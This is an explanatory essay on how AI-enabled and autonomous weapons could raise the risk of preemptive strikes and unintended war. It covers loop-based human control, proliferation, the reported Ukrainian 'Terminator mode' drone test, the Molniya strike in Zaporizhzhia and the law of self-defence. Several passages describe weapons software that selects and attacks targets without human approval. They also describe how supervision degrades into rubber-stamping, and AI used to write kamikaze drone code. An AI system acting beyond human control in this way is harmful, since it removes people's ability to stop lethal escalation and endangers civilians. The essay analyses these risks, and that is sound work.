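# How the spread of AI weapons could lead to preemptive strikes and war without human control

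## AI weapons, human control and the argument in outline

Militaries increasingly use artificial intelligence (AI) to find and choose targets and to guide weapons to them. Since the mid-2010s, some scholars have warned that this could make war more likely. They worry that such weapons will tempt governments to attack before an enemy does, and that the weapons will act too fast for anyone to stop a small clash from growing. Other scholars think the danger is overstated, or at least unproven. The debate belongs to strategic studies, the field that examines how states use and threaten force, and much of its vocabulary comes from the Cold War.

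In a hypothetical crisis, two navies dispute a strait. Each has launched a swarm, a group of small armed drones that coordinate their movements through software, and the two swarms circle close to each other. Neither government has decided on war. Then a camera on one drone records a flash low over the water, which may be a rocket flame or sunlight on a wave. A coordinated attack by one swarm could destroy the other within seconds, so a side that waits for certainty may lose its swarm before it can fire. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability* (Altmann and Sauer, 2017) provides the core of this example, including the sun glint that software mistakes for a rocket flame.

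The crisis could turn into a battle in two ways. The control software could fire by itself in response to the supposed attack, and the other swarm could fire back before either admiral had looked at a screen. In that case, nobody would have chosen the battle. Alternatively, the software could hold its fire, and an admiral who feared losing the whole swarm could order an attack. The admiral would then have chosen the battle, though under pressure that the weapons helped to create.

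### Kinds of weapon

"AI-enabled weapon" is the broadest term in use. It covers any weapon or weapon-directing system in which AI helps find, choose or strike targets. DiNapoli (2026) favours the term in *The End of the Loop* because it leaves open how much the machine does by itself. This is useful because, as Altmann and Sauer point out, a remotely controlled drone and an autonomous one may look identical from the outside.

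Autonomous weapons are a narrower category. The US Department of Defense directive *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), which governs American policy, defines them as weapon systems that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. The definition depends on who picks the target. A homing missile steers itself, but the directive classes it as semi-autonomous if a pilot picked the particular ship it was fired at. The operator may also pick a "specific target group", such as a particular flotilla, but every tank of a certain model would be too broad a group to count.

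This distinction is harder to apply in battle than on paper. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, a July 2026 analysis, gives the example of a brigade that sends a drone swarm against a tank formation. The tanks scatter for cover before the swarm arrives. If the drones then search the area for individual tanks, it is no longer clear whether a person or the software selected the targets.

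Decision-support software proposes targets or courses of action to a person, who then decides; it does not fire weapons itself. According to Just Security, AI was already automating or advising on steps before and after the aiming and firing of weapons in the war in Iran. The company Scale AI has gone further, describing "agentic warfare", in which AI systems would plan, test and carry out multi-step actions. It is unclear where this would fit among the Pentagon's categories.

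People also classify machines by complexity, and *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Scharre and Horowitz, 2015) describes the usual scale. An automatic device gives a simple mechanical response, as a tripwire does, and an automated one follows more elaborate rules. Some writers reserve "autonomous" for machines whose behaviour nobody can predict directly from their code. The boundaries between these categories are vague, and complexity is a poor guide to danger. A landmine is about as simple as a toaster, and both work without supervision, but the landmine is more dangerous because of the task it performs.

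The Phalanx, a rapid-fire gun that has defended American warships since 1980, is near the automatic end of the scale. Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, explains that a sailor normally controls the gun but can switch it to fire by itself if more missiles arrive than a person can track. Scharre and Horowitz counted at least 30 countries with defensive systems that have a supervised mode of this kind. Altmann and Sauer treat such guns only as precursors of autonomous weapons, because the guns repeat a programmed action in a fairly orderly setting and mostly fire at incoming munitions. The Pentagon's definition of autonomous weapons includes them, so writers who agree on the facts about the Phalanx can still disagree about whether autonomous weapons exist.

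A loitering munition circles over an area until it finds a target and then dives into it. The Israeli Harpy has been able to do this against enemy radars since the early 1990s, so it is arguably an autonomous weapon that predates modern AI. Earlier versions of the American Switchblade 600 were less autonomous, because operators largely piloted them and gave up control only at the final dive.

AI-guided drones fall across the middle and upper parts of the scale, as several cases from Just Security show. In Operation Spiderweb, the Ukrainian attack on Russian airfields in June 2025, operators selected the final target groups on their screens. Software on each drone could identify and rank targets, and adjust the flight path after the radio link failed. Russia's V2U, which appeared in February 2025, can reportedly find, select and attack a target without an operator. The Altius drones of the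 American company Anduril can carry out a whole mission alone, but Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still makes the final call on each target. The Altius is thus semi-autonomous only because of a rule about its use, which an owner can change quickly in wartime.

Even after an attack, outsiders may be unable to tell whether the weapon was autonomous. A 2021 United Nations report described the use of the Turkish Kargu-2 drone in Libya against convoys and retreating fighters, without a data link to an operator. Some analysts concluded that the drone had been fully autonomous, which the manufacturer disputes. Targeting software is even harder to classify, because it may be extremely complex but still leave a person to decide on every attack.

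### In, on and out of the loop

The usual terms for human control describe a person's position relative to a "loop", the cycle of finding a target, deciding whether to attack, and attacking. With a human in the loop, the machine waits for a person to approve each attack. With a human on the loop, the machine attacks by itself while a person watches and can stop it. With a human out of the loop, nobody can watch and step in before the attack is over.

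Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, compares these positions by the time between when a system starts to go wrong and when a person can correct it. The longer that time, and the more hazardous the task, the more damage the system can do. A person in the loop can halt a failing weapon before its next attack. A person on the loop loses time to a slow communications link or to working out that something is wrong. With nobody in either role, a faulty weapon could go on attacking the wrong targets until it ran out of ammunition. Other weapons of the same type could fail in the same way at the same time.

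Having a person watch the machine may also provide less control than it seems to. According to *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), by the American advocacy group ARI, on-the-loop supervision turns into rubber-stamping under realistic conditions. ARI attributes this to short decision times and automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without looking for its errors.

Horowitz would drop the loop vocabulary altogether because it implies continuous oversight, which even ordinary weapons lack. He imagines an air-to-air missile that uses AI to find its target after launch. Nobody can overrule it in flight, but a commander has authorised the use of force and an operator has decided to launch, and Horowitz sees human judgment in both acts. This is a reasonable account of who is responsible. But the interval that Scharre identified matters more to how a crisis spreads, because at launch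 a commander cannot know what the enemy will do a minute later.

### The argument in five claims

The case that AI-enabled weapons endanger peace consists of five claims.

1. **AI-enabled weapons will spread widely.** A nuclear bomb requires rare materials and a large state programme. Autonomy comes down mostly to software, which people can copy or steal, and much of the hardware is on sale to civilians.

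2. **They will make striking first pay more, or waiting cost more.** Altmann and Sauer give three reasons: the attacker risks fewer soldiers, spends less money, and can send swarms that arrive from many directions at once and are hard to stop. A side that expects such an attack has a motive to use its own weapons before it loses them.

3. **Their speed will push people out of decisions.** If a weapon that waits for approval loses to one that does not, every military has a reason to remove the wait. In 2016 Robert Work, then US deputy secretary of defense, ruled out delegating lethal authority to machines, with exceptions for tasks faster than human reaction. He conceded that a rival might be "more willing to delegate authority to machines than we are", and that the United States would then have to decide how to compete. In Harvard International Review's *Evolving Technology, Confidence-Building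 Measures, and Autonomous Weapons*, Scharre adds a reason that has little to do with speed: an enemy can cut the link between an aircraft and its controller.

4. **Opposing systems will interact in ways that nobody chose.** Each side can test its own software, but it cannot rehearse a real encounter with the enemy's. Neither side therefore knows in advance what the two will do together.

5. **Ideas of strategy that assume human decision will then fail.** Deterrence, for example, works by persuading a leader that an attack would cost too much. If software opens fire without an order, the threat has nobody to persuade.

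Some of these claims could be true even if others are false. The crisis in the strait requires only two rich navies, but if AI weapons spread widely, the other claims matter in more places. Altmann and Sauer accept that their mechanisms of escalation would not work against an opponent without autonomous weapons, so at least two rivals must own them. Each further owner adds new pairs of rivals, and some of the new owners will field cruder systems.

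A government in full control of its drones could still strike first. It could plan a surprise attack because it expects to lose little, or attack in a crisis because it believes the enemy is about to do so. Machines could also exchange fire without anyone choosing it, but this can continue only if people have already stepped back from control. If someone must approve every shot and has time to think, the exchange stops at the first request for approval. These are separate routes to war, one deliberate and one not, so evidence for one is not evidence for the other. They also call for different safeguards. Requiring human approval would slow an unintended exchange between two swarms, but it would not stop a leader who had decided to attack.

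Preemptive strikes and the loss of human control can still make each other more likely. Commanders who fear losing a swarm have a motive to let software respond to an attack on its own. And a leader who thinks the enemy's drones may fire without orders has less to gain from delaying a strike while diplomats talk.

The claim about strategy is the most ambitious of the five, and it holds only if people really no longer take part in the decision. The claim about striking first does not support it, because the older theories already describe a leader who weighs the risks of attacking against the risks of waiting. Altmann and Sauer do not go as far as the claim about strategy, since they apply Cold War ideas of stability to the new weapons, which makes sense only if those ideas still work.

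### Where the argument comes from

Jürgen Altmann is a physicist at the Technical University of Dortmund, and Frank Sauer is a scholar of international relations at the Bundeswehr University in Munich. They made the case briefly in a 2016 blog post, *Speed kills! Why we need to hit the brakes on “killer robots”*, and developed it in their article the following year. They took two kinds of instability from the Cold War. In an arms race, each side's new weapons lead the other to build more. In crisis instability, a crisis itself gives both sides reasons to attack quickly. Both texts end with a call for a ban, which the blog post supports by saying that nobody had autonomous weapons yet. That premise now looks outdated. Besides the V2U, there is now an American plan for an Autonomous Warfare Command. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent,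 2026) reports that the memo set deadlines for the plan in December 2026.

A 2016 study by Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who later worked at the Pentagon, assumes that an autonomous weapon works properly most of the time and examines what happens when it doesn't. The results include civilian deaths, attacks on friendly troops and unintended escalation in a crisis. In a December 2025 interview with the 80,000 Hours podcast, Scharre drew a comparison with stock markets, where trading happens in milliseconds and prices have suddenly collapsed, and asked whether a "flash war" could happen.

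Michael Horowitz, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, has tested the argument most carefully. His former office at the Pentagon rewrote the directive on autonomous weapons, and he wants the department to adopt these weapons with fewer self-imposed obstacles. But in a seminar that NTI's *Risky Business* summarises, he described the risk to crisis stability from conventional military autonomy as potentially large, and noted that fighting at machine speed can hasten defeat as well as victory.

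Horowitz's fullest treatment, *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (2026), deals mainly with nuclear forces. He finds plausible arguments on both sides and too little evidence for even a weak empirical claim. His main reason for doubt also applies beyond nuclear weapons. Militaries want systems that work, and leaders dislike limits on their options, so both have reasons of their own to keep unreliable software away from the gravest decisions. Horowitz expects that caution to be weakest in states that doubt their second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate after an enemy's first attack.

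## How AI weapons spread and who can get them

The argument begins with the claim that AI-enabled weapons will spread widely. Strategists call this proliferation, a term they use mostly for nuclear arms. Proliferation is horizontal when more actors acquire a weapon, and vertical when an actor that already has it builds more or better ones. During the Cold War, governments tried to limit horizontal proliferation through the Non-Proliferation Treaty and export controls, and vertical proliferation through arms agreements between the United States and the Soviet Union. For AI weapons, horizontal proliferation increases the number of places where armed rivals face each other, and vertical proliferation increases the damage those rivals could do.

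### Why autonomy should spread more easily than nuclear weapons

A state that wants a nuclear bomb needs ore, centrifuges and high-speed fuses, and it has to assemble and test them in secret. Few suppliers sell such things, so inspectors know what to look for. Altmann and Sauer argue that there are far fewer points at which the spread of autonomous weapons can be controlled. Companies and university laboratories do much of the relevant research for civilian purposes, and competition between companies pushes prices down. In 2017 they gave the example of lidar, a laser sensor that self-driving cars use to detect their surroundings. Its price had recently dropped from five figures to a few hundred dollars.

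Software spreads even more easily than parts. Someone who steals the design of a jet engine still has to build the engine, but someone who steals a target-recognition program has a working copy at once. Altmann and Sauer accept that sensors and warheads largely determine what a weapon can do, but they doubt that the leading states can keep their advantage for long, because rivals can steal the software. Engineers may also be able to write it with AI instead of stealing it. In September 2026 The Guardian reported a statement by the AI company Anthropic that Russian developers had used AI to build software for kamikaze drones.

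A remotely flown drone also needs few changes to guide itself. It already has a camera, motors and an explosive charge. Normally the camera sends its picture by radio to an operator, who steers. An engineer can replace the operator with a small computer that has learned from stored examples what a target looks like and steers towards a match. Altmann and Sauer judged in 2017 that a simple version of this was already feasible.

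The war in Ukraine has given both armies a strong motive to take that step. Jamming can disable a piloted drone by drowning out its radio link with noise, but it doesn't affect a drone that needs no link. The Ukrainian article *Спинити розвиток вже неможливо* ("The development can no longer be stopped", LB.ua, 2026) describes growing use of AI drones in the war and explains why jamming may be losing its effect. Both armies already use partly autonomous drones on a large scale. An operator picks a target, and software locks onto it for the final approach. A drone that can follow a chosen truck has much of the equipment it needs to look for trucks by itself.

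Software complicates the distinction between horizontal and vertical proliferation. An army can make thousands of drones more autonomous with a software update, without buying new ones, so arms-control officials who count weapons would miss the change.

AI weapons that are easy to copy may still work poorly. A program that finds a tank on an open road may fail when the tank is under trees, and telling a soldier from a farmer is much harder than finding a tank in either place. Altmann and Sauer expected professional militaries to spend heavily on reliability and on compliance with the laws of war, while less scrupulous buyers would accept crude weapons that fell short on both.

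### The reported test near Bakhmut

On 10 June 2026, New Scientist reported that Ukraine had sent ten fully autonomous quadcopters against Russian soldiers near Chasiv Yar, a town west of Bakhmut, about two years earlier. According to Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026), the drones used a setting known as "Terminator mode", in which they cut their communications link, searched for targets with onboard AI and attacked without any human input into the final decision.

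Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone maker, gave this account of the test at a press event hosted by the Ukrainian embassy. The drones sent back no video, so piloted drones flew over the area afterwards to see what had happened. Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026) reports the result as "a couple of soldiers, one truck".

This evidence is thin because it depends on one man, who sells drone technology, and the Ukrainian government has not confirmed it. Ukraine's rules forbid drones to choose human targets by themselves in the final stage of an attack. The story may seem less likely to be an invention because it is awkward for the government, but the industry had a reason to advertise what its drones could do, since officials at the same event said the government was discussing looser rules with defence companies. The later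 flights could show how many bodies and vehicles there were, but not what the software had recognised or whether it would have spared a civilian.

If the account is true, the autonomy was very simple. Kokhanovskyy said that the drones would kill everything they saw, so the one important decision a person made was where to send them, and the software had to do little more than detect people and vehicles. The results also don't suggest a devastating weapon. One academic who spoke to New Scientist inferred that the test must have shown the military value of keeping people in the loop. That is a guess, but it fits the description of the mission as a one-off. Kokhanovskyy has since moved to a more cautious design. He is now building a 64-drone interceptor battery that still requires a person at the last step, according to an earlier article in Small Wars Journal (2026).

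### The strike in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026 a Russian Molniya, a drone that resembles a small model aeroplane, exploded near a gas station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia, killing a 19-year-old student and two men aged 41 and 48. The strike left physical evidence, and the New York Times published an investigation of the attack in August. According to Meduza's summary of that investigation, *NYT* (2026), Ukrainian experts believe an operator programmed the drone to fly to the gas station. They think its software was then meant to use its training to pick out an object to hit, such as a propane tank.

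The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) reports that the drone failed to get around a nearby building and exploded there without reaching a tank. The software may have chosen the drone's target, but not the three people who died.

Investigators thought the drone was autonomous for several reasons. The Molniya drones they examined had cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator. The one that killed the three civilians was flying in a group of about six, none of which was transmitting radio signals. The drones contained an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a small computer made for robots and machine vision. Its contents were not encrypted, so the experts could read them. They found terrain images, which the drone could use to stay on course, and code that they said showed which kinds of object it had learned to recognise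 and attack.

Of these clues, only the code bears directly on who or what selected the target, and the public knows about it through experts and officials on one side of the war. The missing antennas show that nobody could steer the drone, but that is also true of a missile that flies to stored coordinates. The terrain images could be purely for navigation. Nvidia confirmed from photographs that the computers were its own, but the photographs were of two other drones, which had failed to explode. The wreckage of the drone that killed the civilians does not appear in the newspaper's article. The evidence is therefore good that Russia was sending drones with automatic target recognition to Zaporizhzhia, but weaker on whether software selected the target in the last seconds of this flight.

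Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a research institute in Washington, called it the first documented case of a Russian drone with an autonomous system killing civilians. *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that experts similarly judged these to be the first deaths Russia had caused without a human in the loop. Both judgements are limited to Russia, and the Bakhmut test and the disputed use of the Kargu-2 drone in Libya came earlier.

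Whether the Molniya was an autonomous weapon depends on how narrowly its operator chose the target. Under the Pentagon's directive, a weapon is semi-autonomous rather than autonomous if a person has picked a specific group of targets, and the tanks at one gas station might count as such a group. Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026) disagrees in *AI Is Killing Autonomously*, writing that the operators "selected a target category, not a victim". Both readings are defensible. In either case, people had no control over the drone after launch and could not have called it back when something went wrong.

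Ukraine says Russia has been testing such drones in Zaporizhzhia since May. Ukraine's former defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, says Ukraine is also testing systems in Crimea that select targets independently. By late August, nobody had reported deaths from the Crimean tests.

### How the 2017 forecast has held up

Altmann and Sauer were right about the availability of parts. Nvidia's Jetson Orin computing module costs several hundred dollars. Nvidia says that it does not sell the module in Russia, but that resellers offer it widely and the company cannot track each device. Ukrainian military intelligence found the same module in a new Russian cruise missile, the S-71M Monokhrom. The markings gave a manufacturing date of March 2025, well after Western governments had imposed sweeping export restrictions on Russia.

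The prediction about who would deploy autonomous weapons first was less accurate. The prediction was that if a technologically leading state deployed them, others could easily follow. The known and suspected battlefield cases come from Libya, Ukraine and Russia, and the United States is now reorganising its forces partly in response to what it saw in Ukraine. Heavy jamming and the pressure of a long war seem to have mattered more than a technical lead.

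Armed drones with varying amounts of automation have demonstrably spread among smaller states. Altmann and Sauer counted ten countries developing armed drones in 2016, up from two in 2001. In 2020 Azerbaijan used Turkish armed drones and Israeli loitering munitions to destroy much of Armenia's armour and air defence. In the Libyan case, which comes closest to autonomy, forces allied with a weak government reportedly used an imported weapon that they could not have developed themselves.

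Hamas, Hezbollah and the Islamic State had all used armed drones by 2017, and Yemen's Houthi movement has since attacked ships in the Red Sea with long-range models. Such attacks don't require drones that choose their own targets. The claim that armed groups will acquire drones that do is still largely an inference from the price of the parts and the ease of copying the software. The inference is reasonable because a group that doesn't care whom it kills can skip the hardest engineering problem, which is telling legitimate targets from everyone else.

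Small Wars Journal suggests that AI weapons may also spread because disputed reports can influence what governments buy before anyone has established the facts. The Bakhmut story could therefore encourage imitation even if it turned out to be exaggerated.

### Growth inside the largest arsenals

On 30 September 2026 the US defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would be the American military's 12th combatant command (Peniston, 2026, *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’*). Combatant commands normally direct operations, while the army, navy and other services recruit, train and buy equipment. The new command would have a four-star commander and "service-like authorities", so it could do some of both. Each service would also set up a component command (Myers and Tucker, 2026, *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous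 Warfare Command*).

*Hegseth Announces New Autonomous Warfare Command to Transform Drone Warfare* (Chastain, 2026) quotes a passage in which Hegseth attributed "the proliferation of low-cost, high-precision strike" to cheap computing, AI and commercial manufacturing. Altmann and Sauer had given a similar account of proliferation, but they concluded that states should ban the weapons, while Hegseth wanted the United States to have many more of them.

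The Pentagon has asked for $74 billion for drone and counter-drone technology as part of an attempt to triple spending on autonomous warfare, according to Xinhua's *U.S. defense secretary unveils new "Autonomous Warfare Command"* (2026), which cites The Wall Street Journal. The request is not yet a budget, and it covers much more than autonomous weapons, since it includes defences against drones, and many drones still have pilots. The figure therefore doesn't show how much authority the Pentagon intends to give to software.

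The command does not exist yet either. Vincent describes an internal memo of 30 November that calls for the Pentagon to send its choice of commander to the president by 7 January 2027 and for the command to reach initial operating capability by 1 October 2027. A new command of this kind needs legislation, but the memo's two signatories wrote that the defense secretary can delegate existing authorities if Congress does not act.

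Ukraine and Russia reorganised earlier, creating separate branches for unmanned systems in 2024 and 2025 respectively. These branches resemble the American command more in organisation than in autonomy, because much of their equipment is remotely piloted. China has signalled its intentions mainly through doctrine and displays. In its 2019 defence white paper, it said that "intelligent warfare is on the horizon", meaning warfare organised around AI. At a parade in Beijing in September 2025, it showed uncrewed aircraft, ground robots and large undersea drones. Because a parade reveals little about software, foreign analysts cannot tell from the outside how far these machines would operate without human control.

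That uncertainty can drive an arms race. Altmann and Sauer argue that rivals work especially hard on a new technology when it seems to promise a clear advantage, and that speculation about the other side's progress adds to the urgency. If each side overestimates how autonomous the other's aircraft are, both will build weapons to counter capabilities that the other lacks.

### Counting pairs of rivals

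As more actors acquire AI weapons, the number of pairs that could face each other grows faster than the number of owners, because each new owner forms a pair with every existing one. With *n* owners there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so tripling the owners from ten to thirty raises the number of pairs from 45 to 435, almost tenfold. By Altmann and Sauer's count, armed-drone programmes rose from two to ten, which took the number of pairs from 1 to 45.

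Most of these pairs are harmless, such as the United States and Britain, or two distant countries with no quarrel and no weapons that could reach each other. A crisis needs two actors who are hostile and within range. If each of thirty owners has two such enemies, there are only 30 dangerous pairs (30 × 2/2), about 7 percent of the 435 possible pairs. If the number of enemies per owner stays constant, the number of dangerous pairs grows in proportion to the number of owners, not to its square.

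The number of dangerous pairs greatly affects the overall risk. Suppose, for illustration, that each dangerous pair has a 1 percent chance per year of an accidental clash, independently of the others. The chance of at least one clash in a year would be about 26 percent with 30 pairs and about 99 percent with 435. Using the larger number without checking which pairs are hostile would therefore greatly overstate the danger.

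Three factors push the true figure back up. Range limits attacks less than it seems to, because ships can carry drones across oceans and agents can smuggle them over borders. In Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine launched small drones from trucks deep inside Russia. Pairs of countries are also not independent, because an ally may join a fight that began between two others. Finally, friendly governments sometimes become hostile to each other, and by then they already have weapons they bought for another purpose.

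Machines can drive a clash by themselves only if both rivals have autonomous weapons. So far, there is evidence of target-choosing weapons on both sides for only one pair of rivals, Russia and Ukraine, which were already at war.

### Why owning the weapons is not enough

Michael Horowitz's adoption-capacity theory gives a reason to doubt that cheap parts will enable many groups to use AI weapons effectively. In *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), he argues that the spread of a new way of fighting depends on financial intensity and organisational capital. Financial intensity is how much money the innovation takes, which falls when civilian industry makes similar equipment. Organisational capital is how well a military can change its training, career paths and habits. An innovation spreads quickly if it is cheap and fits existing routines, but stays with a few militaries if it is expensive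 and disruptive.

Aircraft carriers show why both requirements matter. A navy must pay for the ship and its aircraft, and spend many years training pilots, deck crews, mechanics and escort crews to work together. Few navies have managed it, even though the basic idea has been public for a century. Suicide bombing is cheap but requires major organisational change. Horowitz found that established groups with settled methods and hierarchies, such as the Provisional IRA, tended not to adopt it, while younger groups were more willing.

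AI drones resemble the second case more than the first, because many can afford them but the organisational change is harder. Even the richest military has struggled with it. *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports severe technical and structural bottlenecks in the Pentagon's attempts to buy and deploy affordable drones in large numbers. Hegseth seemed to accept this when he said that "Ukraine's lesson is not that one type of drone wins wars" and that the lesson was instead the need for a system that could keep adapting. His plan tries to build organisational capital through new career paths for specialists in autonomous warfare and closer contact between front-line units and engineers.

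If Horowitz is right, the number of owners of AI weapons will grow faster than the number of competent users. An army that buys a hundred self-guided drones still needs intelligence about where to send them, images to train them on, and people who can correct the software when the enemy changes its camouflage. LB.ua's article also discusses dummy targets, which are a cheap way to exploit an army that lacks these resources.

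Autonomy weakens the objection in one respect, since it can replace some of the skills that an army would otherwise have to teach. A self-guided drone needs no expert pilot or jam-resistant radio link, so a small armed group might find it easier to use than a piloted one, at least against targets that are easy to recognise. By Horowitz's own reasoning about suicide bombing, such groups may also change their methods sooner than large armies.

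How a crude weapon affects peace depends on its use. A disarming strike, which aims to destroy an enemy's forces before they can reply, must be almost completely successful. Suppose an enemy has 20 missile launchers and each drone has a 60 percent chance of destroying the launcher it attacks. Three drones per launcher give a 94 percent chance of destroying any one launcher, but only about a 27 percent chance of destroying all 20. Six per launcher raise the chance of destroying all 20 to about 92 percent. Large numbers of cheap drones can therefore make up for poor quality, but only if the attacker has found every launcher and the drones fail independently. Drones with the same software don't fail independently, because a decoy that fools one will probably fool the others.

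Provocation has no such requirements. An armed group that wants two governments to fight, or a faction that wants to wreck a ceasefire, needs only one explosion in the right place. Even an attack that misses its target may be enough. The drone in Zaporizhzhia missed and still killed three people. A mortar or a piloted drone can also provoke a war, but a mortar crew has to get close, and defenders can jam a piloted drone's signals. A self-guided drone can be launched from farther away than a mortar and doesn't depend on a pilot's signals.

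An attack with AI weapons may also be hard to trace. Small Wars Journal argues that weapons without a data link leave few operator logs or video feeds behind, which makes an attack easier to deny. Zaporizhzhia is a partial counterexample, because some of the drones failed to explode and investigators found a good deal to read on their unencrypted computers. But those investigators already knew who was attacking the city. In a crisis between two states not yet at war, investigators would learn little about who had sent a drone from a civilian computer bought through a reseller, and a government under pressure might respond before it knew who was responsible.

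## Preemptive and preventive strikes

A preemptive strike is an attack on an enemy whose own attack seems imminent, while a preventive strike is an attack on a rival who is not about to attack but may become more dangerous later. AI weapons could give governments reasons for both. A commander who fears losing a swarm of these weapons within seconds has a reason to preempt, and a government that expects a rival to gain a lasting lead in AI has a reason to attack years before that happens.

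The Pentagon's dictionary defines preemption strictly, requiring "incontrovertible evidence that an enemy attack is imminent" (quoted in Lindley, 2006, *The Practice of Pre-emptive and Preventive Wars*). It defines a preventive war as one started in the belief that war is inevitable, though not imminent, and that waiting would be riskier. Scholars of international relations use "preventive" more broadly, to include attacks meant to stop the balance of power from shifting against the attacker.

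The strategist Colin Gray distinguishes preemptive from preventive war by who has chosen to fight. In *The Implications of Preemptive and Preventive War Doctrines*, Gray (2007) argues that before a preemptive strike the enemy has already chosen war, and the defender decides only whether to absorb the first blow. In a preventive war the attacker makes the choice, which Gray likens to "shooting on suspicion" but still considers necessary on rare occasions. The political scientist Richard Betts distinguishes the two mainly by the evidence for them. In *Striking First*, Betts (2003) finds preemption easier to justify because an enemy's visible preparations are better evidence of a coming attack than a forecast of the distant future. AI weapons threaten this distinction because preparations to attack with them may be much less visible.

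### What the law of self-defence asks

The UN Charter forbids states to use force against each other, with few exceptions. Article 51 preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", which, read literally, would require a state to wait until it is attacked. The United States and some other governments also accept an older rule, known as the Caroline test. It arose from a dispute that began in 1837, when British forces destroyed the American steamer *Caroline*, which had been supplying rebels in Canada. Daniel Webster, the US secretary of state, later replied that a state could act in this way only if the need was immediate and overwhelming and left "no choice of means". Under the test, a state may strike first only if it faces an imminent attack and has no peaceful way to stop it, and it must use no more force than the threat requires.

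A right of preventive self-defence has much less support. Just Security's *An Unserious Justification for an Unnecessary War* (2026) points out that the US government did not claim this right even for its 2003 invasion of Iraq, arguing instead that Iraq had broken the terms of a Security Council ceasefire resolution.

Betts doubts that the law has much influence on decisions to strike first, and knows of no government that thought a war strategically necessary but held back because it was illegal. The law does influence how governments describe their strikes afterwards. An attacker has good reason to call any strike preemptive, so official labels are weak evidence of what kind of strike it was.

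### Israel's attacks in 1967 and 1981

Israel's attack on Egypt in June 1967 is the usual example of preemption. Egypt had moved troops into the Sinai desert and closed the Strait of Tiran to Israeli ships. Israel called up its reserves, who made up a large part of its workforce, so its economy could not sustain a long mobilisation. On 5 June Israeli aircraft destroyed most of the Egyptian air force on the ground. Betts considers this the only preemptive war that was clearly right, but describes the evidence as circumstantial. Historians still disagree about whether Egypt's president, Gamal Abdel Nasser, intended to attack. The usual example therefore does not meet the Pentagon's standard of "incontrovertible evidence".

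The usual example of a preventive strike is Israel's air strike of June 1981 on Osirak, a nuclear reactor near Baghdad. Israel feared that Iraq might build a nuclear bomb years later, not that it was already preparing an attack. The UN Security Council condemned the strike unanimously. As Just Security recounts, the United States said that the "military capacity to injure or even to destroy another State" did not by itself justify force.

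The strike may not have achieved much either. Betts notes that a bomb programme also needs plants to reprocess plutonium or enrich uranium, and that it is unclear whether Iraq was close to having them in 1981. Iraq could enrich uranium within a decade anyway. The attack may have slowed its programme or spurred it on.

### The attacks on Iran

Israel began bombing Iran on 13 June 2025, and on 22 June the United States struck three Iranian nuclear sites. In its *Letter dated 27 June 2025 from the Chargé d’affaires a.i* (2025), the US Mission to the United Nations wrote that Israel had responded to "the threat posed by Iran's nuclear and ballistic missile programmes", and that the American aim was to stop Iran from obtaining and using a nuclear weapon. This reasoning is close to that behind the Osirak strike, because it concerns a weapon Iran did not yet have.

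The letter also described the fighting as the latest stage of an existing war, in which Iran had fired hundreds of ballistic missiles at Israel in 2024. If that is right, Israel was continuing a war rather than starting one, and neither "preemptive" nor "preventive" fits. Critics reply that Iran's 2024 barrages followed Israeli attacks, including one on an Iranian government building in Damascus, and that Israel struck in 2025 while Iran and the United States were still negotiating. The existing hostility makes the 2025 strikes harder to classify, but their stated purpose was preventive.

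The war with Iran that began on 28 February 2026 is harder to classify because officials gave many reasons for it. D'Alessandra (2026), in *Operation Epic Fury and the International Law on the Use of Force*, groups the American reasons into protecting Iranian protesters, changing the regime and self-defence. Israel's defence minister called the attack pre-emptive, Reuters reported, while Iran called it unprovoked.

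The US secretary of state, Marco Rubio, made the most explicit case for preemption on 2 March. According to Axios' *Rubio's war remarks blow open MAGA elites' Israel split* (2026), Rubio said Washington had known that Israel was about to attack and that Iran would respond by hitting American forces, so waiting would have meant more American casualties. But Rubio also told reporters the operation had to happen "no matter what". His reason, Mothership (2026) reports, was that in about a year Iran would have enough missiles and drones to "hold the whole world hostage". By this account, the war was preventive, and the expected Israeli attack explained only why it began when it did.

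Just Security's *Double Preemption, Imminence, and the U.S. Attack Against Iran* (2026) argues that even the explanation for the attack's timing fails. That explanation is less certain than ordinary preemption because it depends on two predictions, that Israel would attack Iran and that Iran would then strike the Americans. More importantly, the United States had spent months planning the attack with Israel, and a government cannot claim self-defence against the consequences of an attack that it is helping to carry out and could have stopped.

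The administration later dropped the claim of imminence. In March, the US Mission to the United Nations' *Letter dated 10 March 2026 from the Permanent Representative* (2026) still argued that any judgement of imminence must take account of Iran's decades of hostile conduct. The US State Department's legal opinion of 21 April, *Operation Epic Fury and International Law* (2026), said that the United States "does not rely on a theory of imminence". It relied instead on an armed conflict that had been going on since at least June 2025. Lawfire's *Three independent justifications for the U.S./Israeli operations against Iran* (2026) reports that the war's defenders agreed that if the conflict had never ended, it didn't matter whether Iran was about to attack.

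Critics have two main replies, both in Just Security's *On the State Department Memorandum “Operation Epic Fury and International Law”* (2026). First, President Trump had announced the "Official END" of the 2025 war. Second, the existence of an armed conflict determines which rules govern the fighting, not whether a state was entitled to start it. Russia and Ukraine had been in conflict since 2014, but that did not make Russia's full invasion in 2022 lawful. Another contributor to Just Security cautions that the history is too complicated for the critics to be so certain.

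Whether or not it was legal, the 2026 attack looks preventive in the strategic sense. The United States did not show that Iran was preparing to strike first, and it complained most consistently about weapons Iran was building. AI helped to select targets in the war, but officials did not mention a threat from Iranian AI in any of these justifications.

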